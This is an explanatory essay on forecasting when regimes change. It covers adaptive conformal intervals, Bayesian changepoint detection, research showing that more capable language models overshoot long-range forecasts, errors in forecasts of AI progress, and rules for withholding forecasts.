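Conformal prediction's 90% coverage guarantee is an average over possible data sets and new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If one year in ten is a crisis, intervals that contain the outcome 95% of the time in calm years and 45% of the time in crisis years still meet the guarantee.

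The method does have one useful built-in limit. With eight or fewer past errors, it cannot guarantee 90% coverage with any finite interval, so it returns every possible value. A forecaster with only eight resolved ten-year forecasts would have to say that inflation in 2036 could be anything. Few forecasting methods signal ignorance so plainly, but here the signal reflects a shortage of data. It would disappear once a ninth forecast resolved, even if the economy had since changed.

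### Adaptive intervals and their blind spot

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed a version for data that keep changing. It adjusts the width of its intervals after each hit or miss:

1. Start with a target miss rate of 10%, and set the working miss rate α to 10% as well.
2. Issue an interval that should miss with probability α, judging by past errors.
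3. When the outcome arrives, record err = 1 for a miss and err = 0 for a hit.
4. Replace α with α + γ(0.10 − err), where γ is a small step size, and return to step 2.

With the paper's γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α from 10% to 10.05%, which narrows the next interval slightly, so it takes nine hits to cancel out one miss.

Gibbs and Candès proved that, with these settings, the share of misses after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 181/T. This holds for any data, even data chosen by an opponent. The proof shows that α stays within fixed limits. If α falls below zero, for example, the interval covers every value and can't miss, so α has to rise again. α can stay within those limits only if there are roughly nine hits for every miss.

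The guarantee therefore limits only the average miss rate, not how uninformative the forecasts can be. It allows that rate to be off target by up to 72 percentage points after 250 daily forecasts, and by up to 1.8 after 10,000. A forecaster could meet a 10% target by saying "any value at all" nine days out of ten and naming an impossible value on the tenth.

Because α depends only on past hits and misses, the interval the day before a crash is exactly as wide as it would have been with no crash coming. If forecast errors then exceed every error on record, and the forecaster does not add the new errors to that record, it will miss 23 times in a row before α drops below zero and the interval covers everything.

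Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock prices by predicting daily volatility and measuring coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain the outcome, over moving two-year windows. By this measure, the method did well. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed badly, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90%. But even 23 misses in a row, about a month of trading, would lower a two-year average by only about four percentage points. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds over shorter periods, but its method also detects a change only from the outcomes.

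Outcomes also arrive late, so a forecaster who issues a ten-year forecast every month gets no feedback for the first ten years. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that the adaptive method then splits into separate sequences, one for each step of the delay. The monthly forecaster would have 120 sequences, each corrected once a decade.

In simulations with correlated forecast errors, adapting the intervals to past errors improved them while the delay between forecast and outcome was shorter than the errors' memory, the time it takes for their correlation to fall to about 37%. The benefit disappeared when the two were about equal. If errors have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, their memory is 9.5 months. Another simulation used a process that switches at random between two equally common regimes. When the delay equals the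 memory of the regimes, the outcome has a 32% chance of falling under a different regime from the one in force when the forecaster issued the interval. With longer delays, this chance approaches 50%.

Even the widening of an adaptive interval is hard to interpret. Over 1,000 forecasts, a forecaster with perfect 90% intervals would expect 100 misses, give or take about 9.5 by chance. A method that holds the total closer to 100 than this has to widen its intervals after a run of bad luck even though nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that controlling the long-run miss rate more tightly than chance allows always makes coverage at individual moments less accurate when the data are stable. The fixed-step adaptive method falls into this category, so a user can't treat a wider interval as evidence of a regime change. (Change-point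 algorithms look for such evidence directly.)

### When stronger models forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* provides the clearest evidence that better models do not necessarily need fewer corrections. Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute tested 29 language models from seven providers. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks. The scores ranged from 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6.

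The first test used games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival empires. The researchers froze each game partway through and gave the models a report of about 350 lines on its state. The models then predicted quantities such as an empire's treasury or population at seven later points. For each quantity, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th (a value with a 10% chance of being too high) to the 90th, and the researchers calculated a CRPS from these. Since the games were new, the models couldn't have seen the outcomes in training.

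At the shortest horizon, the rank correlation between capability and CRPS accuracy was +0.67, so the stronger models generally forecast better. At the longest horizon, it was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The reversal appeared in the four quantities that often fell during a game: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. It didn't appear in the number of technologies, which can never fall, or in the overall score, which is bounded. Of the four, only treasury showed a statistically significant effect by itself.

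To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. Each grew exponentially until a public-health intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%, after which cases peaked and declined. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers, with no indication of what they represented, and made forecasts up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. For series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way, it was +0.61, and making the drop permanent gave +0.70. (An appendix describes the first of these controls as showing no effect, which still means no reversal.)

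A sudden fall alone therefore doesn't put stronger models at a disadvantage. The researchers conclude that the reversal requires both accelerating growth and a regime change. They didn't test accelerating growth without a regime change, so the evidence that the regime change is necessary is weaker.

The index can't show which feature of stronger models causes the problem, so the researchers also compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A base model is trained only to continue text, while post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash. The table gives their CRPS at 210 days, where lower is better. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series.

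| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they increased the error far more than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the typical forecast but made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics. In the larger model, this happened in 63% of them, and the median error also rose. The largest errors are absurd as predictions of infections, since no simulated population exceeded one million, but the models had no information that the numbers represented people. Post-training combines several procedures,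 and the experiment doesn't show which one was responsible.

### Wider forecasts in the wrong place

The stronger models raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth, while their 10th percentiles hardly moved relative to the outcomes. In the games, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, but the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat.

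CRPS penalises a 90th percentile by 0.9 times the shortfall if the outcome is above it and by 0.1 times the excess if the outcome is below it. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a day. A weaker model puts its 90th percentile at 3,000, and a stronger one puts it at 50,000. If cases reach 10,000, the penalties are 6,300 for the weaker model and 4,000 for the stronger. If cases instead fall to 200, the penalties are 280 for the weaker model and 4,980 for the stronger.

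In the games, the stronger models also made wider forecasts, with a correlation of +0.73 between capability and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile. This matters if an AI forecaster is meant to express ignorance through a wide distribution, because these distributions widened mostly upwards, in the direction of the trend. Their width showed how far the growth might go if it continued, but reflected little of the possibility that it would stop.

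The stronger models did better on one ordinary test of calibration. About 90% of outcomes should fall below a forecaster's 90th percentile, but on average only 61% did in the games, and stronger models tended to be closer to 90%. The researchers explain that higher upper tails help in the rare cases where outcomes get that high but hurt in the more common cases where they don't. Their measles results don't fit this explanation well, because 79% of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the models' 90th percentiles. The size of the overshoots probably matters more than their number. Five models had average errors of more than 100,000 measles cases at the longest lead time, while some of the most accurate averaged about 400 at 16 weeks.

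### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The most informative test on real data used weekly measles counts from US states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. It included every season with enough data, 1,339 in all, regardless of severity. The correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was +0.64 two weeks ahead, zero at about eight weeks, and −0.41 at 20 weeks. The result depends somewhat on the choice of models, since leaving out the three from Mistral weakens the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

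The other three data sets contained a break the researchers already knew about. They covered COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005, and consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The table gives the correlations for unlabelled numbers, for the same numbers with the cue "the current trend may or may not continue", and for numbers with a label identifying them.

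| Data | Unlabelled | With the cue | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | −0.54 | −0.60 | +0.39 |
| House prices | −0.67 | −0.26 | above zero |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 | −0.50 | no improvement |

Reminding the models that trends can end did little, except perhaps for house prices. Naming the subject worked for COVID-19, but the models may have recalled the outcome rather than predicted it, because the label gave the country and start date, and most of them had probably been trained on accounts of what happened next. For measles, the label identified the numbers only as data on a communicable disease, and the 20-week correlation improved from −0.50 to −0.08 but remained negative.

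In the hyperinflation episodes, the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in their forecasts. When the researchers asked four of them what had been happening in each country at the time, they correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Even when a forecast mentions a possible regime change, its numbers may not allow for one. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but then continued "But following the trend..." and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

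Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 in modern US data and +0.22 in historical epidemics, and neither differed significantly from zero. Before testing either disease, the researchers had hypothesized that accelerating growth with a possible break was the trigger, and they took the influenza result as a sign that disease data alone don't cause the problem. They suggest that influenza epidemics don't overshoot far enough, since even the most explosive had a median overshoot of only three times. That is plausible, but it adds a size condition that the original hypothesis lacked. The historical test also included only seven models, too few to show much.

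The researchers acknowledge other limits. Because they chose three of the real data sets for their known breaks, they can't say how often models fail this way in ordinary use. They controlled differences in capability only in the Llama comparison and merely observed them elsewhere. They also set most models to use minimal reasoning on everything except the games, although turning reasoning on for three strong models made little difference to the measles results at long range. The models also didn't search for news, which a working AI forecaster would do. The experiment shows that skill at short range can't be assumed to extend to long range and that the ranking of models can reverse, but not that every long-range forecast gets worse as models improve.

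### Why a single threshold missed the failure

The same models showed the opposite result when judged by Brier score on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy. To rule out an effect of the question format, the researchers took the models' percentile forecasts for the four quantities that often fell and calculated the probability each forecast implied that the outcome would exceed the median result. The stronger models did better when scored on those probabilities (+0.50) but worse when the same forecasts were scored by CRPS (−0.51).

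Suppose two forecasters predict the number of measles cases, and both give a 70% chance of exactly 300. One puts the remaining 30% on 2,000 cases and the other puts it on 200,000. The outcome is 300. Both gave a 30% chance of more than 1,000 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.09 on that question. CRPS adds up that 0.09 over every threshold between 300 and the forecaster's higher number, which gives 153 for the first forecaster and 17,973 for the second.

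A Brier score can never exceed 1, however far a forecast overshoots. Moving the threshold within the normal range does little to reveal the overshoot. On the measles data, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the stronger models did better at every one. Those models did worse at case numbers so high that few people would think to ask about them, but a score covering the whole range of outcomes would include those numbers.

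The right score depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who only needs to know whether cases will pass 1,000 should prefer the stronger models in this experiment. A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare needs the whole distribution, and a forecaster that assigns a 30% chance to 200,000 cases would badly mislead it. Most public tests of AI forecasters use yes-or-no questions, so the hospital can learn little about this danger from a forecaster's high ranking.

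## How a forecaster can detect that the regime has changed

The language models that overshot the simulated epidemics had seen only rising case numbers, so their data contained no break to notice. They failed because they didn't allow for a future one. A forecaster worried about regime change has to notice when a break has happened, estimate how often breaks happen, and foresee the next one. Statisticians have dependable general methods for the first two tasks, provided there are enough data, but none for the third. People who do foresee a break usually know something specific about the process, such as the date of a vote.

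### Noticing a break

Many later detectors build on a method that Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, designed for data that arrive one observation at a time. Its central quantity is the run length, the number of observations since the last break. Nobody can observe the run length directly, so the method keeps a probability for every possible value. It also needs a hazard rate H, the chance that the regime ends at any given step. Each new observation triggers one round of updating:

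1. For each possible run length r, calculate how probable it made the new observation, using only the last r observations. Call this π(r). For a run length of zero, use a prior distribution that describes an unfamiliar regime.
2. Multiply the old probability of r by π(r).
3. Move a share 1 − H of the result to run length r + 1, in case the regime continues, and add the remaining share H to run length zero, in case it has just ended.
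4. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.
5. Forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

If H is constant, the probability of run length zero is always exactly H after each round, however strange the latest observation was. The method therefore can't detect a break as it happens. It needs later observations, which short run lengths will predict better than long ones if the regime has changed.

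Suppose a forecaster checks each month whether inflation came in above or below its median forecast. While the old regime lasts, each result has a 50% chance, and there is a 2% chance of a break each month. After a break, the chance that inflation comes in above the median is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. The forecaster starts out certain that the old regime holds. If inflation comes in above the median every month, the probability that the regime has changed is 8% after three months, 21% after five, 59% after eight and 82% after ten.

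A forecaster that assumes a higher hazard rate reaches a 50% probability of a break sooner but raises more false alarms. The table shows this tradeoff for a forecaster that sounds an alarm only when an unbroken run of results on one side pushes that probability above 50%.

| Assumed monthly hazard | Run needed | Average wait for a false alarm if nothing changes | Average delay if 90% of months are now above |
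|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| 2% | 8 months | 255 months | 13 months |
| 0.5% | 10 months | 1,023 months | 19 months |

The full method also responds to runs with an exception or two, which shortens both waits. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the share of months above the median rises only to 60%, a forecaster waiting for eight such months in a row needs 138 months on average. At a hazard of 2% a month, regimes last 50 months on average, so the new regime would usually end before the forecaster detected it.

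Adams and MacKay tried their method on measurements from a well, daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the drops in run length matched the visible jumps, and the forecasts widened after each jump because the method had little data about the new regime. For the Dow, they marked events such as the 1973 oil embargo on the chart beside the run lengths. These examples show that the method finds plausible breaks, but Adams and MacKay didn't count false alarms or measure delays.

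### Estimating how often breaks happen

Adams and MacKay set their hazard rates by hand, at one break per 250 trading days for the Dow and one per 1,000 weeks for the mines. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) tunes the rate on a small sample of the series. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) learns a constant rate from the data as they arrive. Both methods need data that contain breaks, and *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) warns that prediction becomes difficult when the rate is very low.

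A forecaster who has seen only a few breaks can't estimate the monthly chance of another precisely. Three breaks in 150 months suggest a chance of 2% a month, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%. Even a forecaster who has seen no breaks in 150 months can't rule out 2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of going so long without one. Pooling data from several countries or markets adds less information than it seems to, since one shock often hits many of them.

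### Turning the hazard rate into a horizon

If the hazard is a constant h per month, the present regime survives k months with probability

S(k) = (1 − h)^k

If a regime has a 2% chance of ending each month, its chance of surviving falls below 50% after about 34 months and is 48% (0.98³⁶) at 36 months. This gives the forecaster a second horizon, separate from its skill horizon. A forecaster may have a record of skill at five years, but if it earned that record within one regime, the regime will probably end before the forecaster's next five-year forecast resolves.

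The date at which the odds are even depends heavily on the hazard rate. It ranges from about one year to 14 years away across the interval for the rate estimated from three breaks in 150 months. Adams and MacKay's rate for the Dow would give a regime only a 5% chance of lasting three years. A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should also give very long survival a higher probability. If rates of 1% and 3% a month seem equally likely, the regime has a 16% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 9% at a known rate of 2%.

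Past this horizon the forecaster can still give a probability, by averaging over the two possibilities:

forecast = S(k) × (forecast if the regime continues) + (1 − S(k)) × (forecast if it has changed)

For example, a forecaster might give a 25% chance of US inflation above 3% if the present regime continues and 50% if it has changed. With a hazard of 2%, the averages are:

| Lead time | Chance that the regime survives | Forecast |
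|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 78% | 30% |
| 36 months | 48% | 38% |
| 60 months | 30% | 43% |
| 120 months | 9% | 48% |

At ten years, nearly all of the forecast comes from the 50% figure, which has the least evidence behind it. Readers can see this from the survival column but not from the forecast column alone.

The 50% has to come from somewhere. Adams and MacKay draw each new regime from a fixed prior distribution and assume that it is unrelated to the previous regime. An inflation forecaster could build such a prior from earlier periods in the United States and from countries with other monetary policies. That works if the next regime resembles one of those. If the forecaster expects a particular change, such as a higher inflation target, it can forecast under that change and keep a wide distribution for the rest. (How to word such conditions is a separate problem.)

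None of this helps much if the forecaster has never thought of the regime that arrives. Sempere (2023) suspects in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that this is likely with AI. Sempere still thinks it would be a mistake to replace forecasting with scenario planning, which may rely even more on the assumption that planners know the shape of events to come.

### Transformers that average over possible breaks

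Language models may be able to do this kind of averaging without being programmed to. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can adapt to data in their prompt while their weights stay fixed. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple kind of break, some transformer can approximate the best possible average over break dates to any desired accuracy.

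The proof builds such a transformer. Its early layers keep running totals of the data and, for each candidate break date, subtract the total up to that date to summarize the data that came after it. Later layers make a prediction from each summary and weight it by how well its break date explains the data. The network needs more components for looking up earlier positions as the number of candidate dates grows, but one is enough if the date is known.

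The theorem assumes a single break, with a linear relation between inputs and outputs on each side of it. It shows only that suitable weights exist, so Dudley and colleagues trained small transformers to test whether training would produce them. Each training sequence had 30 examples and a break somewhere between positions 10 and 20. In 5,000 test sequences, all with the break at position 12, the errors of models that weren't given the date jumped to almost ten times the baseline. A model that received notice of the break one step later recovered immediately, while the models without the date needed several more examples. Their errors closely tracked those of the optimal average. They were also less accurate before the break, because their predictions already allowed for one. A second experiment, with sequences in which each state depended on the one before, gave similar results.

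Every training sequence contained exactly one break, always in the same stretch, so these models, unlike real forecasters, never had to judge whether a break would come at all. The result makes it plausible that a language model could learn to hedge against regime change, but it doesn't show that current models have learned to, and those that overcommitted to growth trends evidently hadn't learned to hedge enough.

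Dudley and colleagues also gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of real breaks. In a test on Thai disease data from 1980 to 2021, giving the model the distance in time to each change in health policy cut its error by about 25% in forecasts issued shortly before the change. Every version of the model also received an input for whether the policy should push cases up or down. In a second test, giving the model the distance to the nearest Federal Reserve announcement improved next-day forecasts of the federal funds rate and the S&P 500. Both tests show the value of having a date in advance, but neither required the model to detect a break.

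### What language models add when they read

A language model that reads the news can learn of some breaks before they affect the data. Suppose the Federal Reserve hints that it will tolerate higher inflation, and the forecaster in the earlier example now sees a 50% chance that the regime has changed. Three months of inflation above its median forecast would raise that chance to 67%, whereas a forecaster with only the inflation data would put it at 8%.

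The benefit depends on reading the news correctly, which researchers have tested mostly in hindsight. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) combines the votes of ten detection algorithms to locate a break in a series, then uses a language model to suggest the cause. The test used seven series with one documented break each, such as LaGuardia Airport's passenger numbers around the attacks of September 2001 and Japan's nuclear power output around the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

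The vote found six of the seven breaks and raised four false alarms. A single algorithm, chosen automatically to suit each series, found three breaks and raised one false alarm. A detection counted as correct if it was within three data points of the true break. This margin is wide for Ireland's national debt, a series of only 21 annual figures, because a date picked at random would have had a one-in-three chance of counting as correct.

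GPT-4o identified the right cause for two of the six breaks that the vote detected, and Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 each did so for four, according to another language model that judged the answers. Lukassen and colleagues didn't report the models' explanations for the four false alarms. Those may matter more, because a convincing story about a break that never happened could lead a forecaster to abandon a sound base rate. In one invented case about a company's user numbers, the system reported that it couldn't explain a break when the relevant memo was missing from its documents. That is encouraging, but one case doesn't show how often the system would do this.

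*EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose and tune break detectors for financial data. The paper reports that its agent outperformed other language-model agents on four benchmark datasets. The agent improves by checking its attempts against already labelled breaks, so it suits markets with long histories better than a political system that has changed once.

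All these systems explain or locate past breaks. Wu and colleagues' study of research trends suggests that predicting breaks can be much harder. Its models recognised shifts when given the later papers, but did barely better than guessing when they had to predict the shifts in advance.

### Trying to foresee the next break

If the hazard rate c is constant, the data can't help to predict the next break, so a regime that has lasted thirty years is no more likely to end at the next step than one that began last month. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) shows that the probability of exactly l more steps before the break is then c(1 − c)^l, whatever the forecaster has observed.

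A forecaster can predict when a regime will end if regimes have typical lengths. Agudelo-España and colleagues extend the run-length method to estimate the time left in the present regime, and apply it to medical recordings. For example, sounds played to a sleeper help only during the rising part of a slow brain wave, so a device that plays them must estimate how much of that part remains. The method learns typical durations from recordings with labelled breaks. Heartbeats and sleep patterns repeat thousands of times in such recordings, whereas monetary regimes have been few and have varied widely in length.

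Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for early-warning signals that would work without such repetition. The idea is that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In a simple model, next month's deviation from normal is φ times this month's deviation plus random noise. When φ is 0.5, half a disturbance is gone after one month. When φ is 0.9, the same decay takes between six and seven months, and the variance of the series is almost four times as large. A rise in autocorrelation (the correlation between successive values) or in variance might therefore warn of a break.

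Signals such as rising autocorrelation produce many false alarms in short records. When the true autocorrelation is 0.5, estimates from 60 months of data typically fall between about 0.3 and 0.7, so an apparent rise may be due to chance. A forecaster who watches 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Autocorrelation can also rise for harmless reasons, such as disturbances becoming more persistent.

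Warning signals also miss any break that comes from outside the system. A forecaster could not have predicted the 2001 attacks from LaGuardia's passenger numbers, or the 2011 earthquake from Japan's nuclear output. Economic and political regimes often end because of outside decisions or shocks like these. An AI forecaster could raise its hazard rate in response to a well-understood warning signal, but it would rarely have grounds to say when the break will come.

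### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress offers a test of these ideas. Alexander calls it a "forecasting anomaly" because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

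Todd (2026) lists many such errors, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a mathematics test and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open problem of Millennium rank around 2054 (median) | Solved in September 2026 |
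| Todd: 7% chance of this by the end of 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

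Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. Cotra (2026) describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, the best measured time horizon at 50% success was about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite this uncertainty, she already felt her forecast was much too conservative.

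Other forecasts were too high. The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, later checked its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, and four were too optimistic. It deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its sample is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

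The errors depend on what people were forecasting. They mostly underestimated benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario that Nardo examines, contains technical predictions that held up, including the size of the largest training run of 2024, but its political and cultural predictions mostly didn't.

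### What one miss shows, and what many show

A forecast of 5% doesn't rule an event out, so the Millennium solution doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong. How much it should count against them depends on what probability a better understanding of AI's mathematical ability would have given. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 10% chance that the forecasters misunderstood that ability. If a better understanding would have given the solution a 50% chance, the reader's estimate should rise to about 53%. If it would have given only a 10% chance, the estimate should rise to about 18%.

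A record without misses can also mislead. While the regime lasts, a forecaster who ignores possible breaks will look slightly better than one who allows for them, just as someone who gives nuclear war a 0% chance scores perfectly until such a war breaks out.

Many misses in the same direction can come from a single missed regime change, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. If the six outcomes in the table were independent and forecasters were equally likely to err either way, all six would be underestimated only one time in 64, but the outcomes aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, he was too low on several questions at once, so the misses are better understood as one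 missed regime change.

Timing also exaggerates the pattern. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as early as April, but usually nobody can show it was too high until the year is over. Any list compiled in October will therefore contain too many underestimates. Todd also identifies a mistake unrelated to regime change. He hadn't appreciated that, on the curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

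Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly. One argument for their view is that good forecasters will sometimes make a cluster of related errors, and people will notice the field where it happens. If each of ten fields had a 5% chance of such a cluster, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Older evidence also gives this view some support. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted 32 milestones, and found the respondents' overall expectations "just right".

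Bad luck is a weaker explanation when errors continue after people could have corrected them. Todd says his forecasts improved once he accepted the faster trend at the end of 2025. Cotra also considered the faster trend in January 2026, but raised her forecast only from just under 20 hours to 24. The summer forecast for the Millennium Problems came after results on many benchmarks had already exceeded expectations. For AI's technical abilities, the evidence suggests that forecasters do tend to expect a return to the old trend. It doesn't support raising every forecast about AI, given the record on jobs, output and politics.

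A forecaster in the summer of 2026 could have treated the faster trend as a possible new regime. If it had given a 60% chance that this regime applied to mathematics, with a 40% chance of a solution under the new regime and 5% under the old one, its forecast would have been 26%, and its Brier score for the Millennium question would have been 0.55 instead of 0.90. These probabilities benefit from hindsight, but a forecaster could have done the calculation at the time.

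## When to withhold a forecast

A forecaster can always produce a number by averaging over an old regime and a possible new one, even with little evidence, but can also decline to give it. Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of when a system should decline to answer, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

### Chow's rule and the price of answering less

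Under Chow's rule, a system should answer only when the expected penalty for answering is lower than the penalty for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a refusal, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure of being right. The same reasoning works for probabilities. A forecaster that believes its own probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), so if the penalty for withholding is 0.16, it should withhold every forecast between 20% and 80%.

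Researchers now call this selective prediction. A selector is a rule g that takes a question x and returns 1 to issue the forecast or 0 to abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures of the result:

coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = E[loss | g(x) = 1]

Coverage is the share of questions the forecaster answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those. Most selectors calculate an uncertainty score for each question and abstain when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if questions with higher scores tend to have higher losses, also reduces selective risk.

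The table lists ten invented forecasts, starting with those furthest from 50%. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the forecaster issues that forecast and all those above it, and withholds the rest.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Yes | 0.000 | 10% | 0.000 |
| 3% | No | 0.001 | 20% | 0.001 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.003 | 30% | 0.001 |
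| 7% | No | 0.005 | 40% | 0.002 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.810 | 50% | 0.164 |
| 85% | Yes | 0.023 | 60% | 0.140 |
| 20% | No | 0.040 | 70% | 0.126 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.090 | 80% | 0.121 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.360 | 90% | 0.148 |
| 55% | No | 0.303 | 100% | 0.163 |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Withholding the two forecasts nearest 50% leaves 80% coverage and cuts the risk from 0.163 to 0.121. Withholding five raises it back to 0.164, because the 10% forecast was confident and wrong, and fewer good forecasts remain to offset it in the average. Withholding the 10% and 40% forecasts instead would have given a risk of 0.058 at 80% coverage, but choosing them would have required knowing the outcomes.

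Selective risk means little without coverage, and a fair comparison between models holds coverage fixed. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first seems more reliable, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

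### Stopping partway through a forecast

Someone who asks for inflation over the next ten years wants a series of forecasts, and the forecaster may be able to give only some of them. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) gives the best way to abstain in three versions of this problem. In full abstention, the forecaster issues the whole series or nothing. In partial abstention, it starts at the first step and can stop at any later one. In interval abstention, it can forecast any unbroken stretch of the series.

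For full abstention, the best rule is to reject the series when

ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_H > τ

Here ρₜ is the expected loss at step t, given what the forecaster has seen, and H is the number of steps. The threshold τ depends on the coverage the user wants. For 80% coverage, τ is the value that 80% of series fall below.

In the other two versions, partial and interval abstention, the forecaster gets a fixed reward for each step it forecasts. It chooses where to stop (partial) or which stretch to forecast (interval) so that total expected loss minus total reward is as low as possible. The size of the reward again depends on the coverage the user wants. Suppose the expected losses over six months are 9, 7, 3, 2, 4 and 8, as might happen after a brief shock. Under full abstention with a threshold of 30, the forecaster rejects the whole series because the losses total 33. With a reward of 6 per month,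 it forecasts months one to five under partial abstention, accepting high losses in the first two months to reach the lower ones that follow. Under interval abstention, it forecasts only months three to five.

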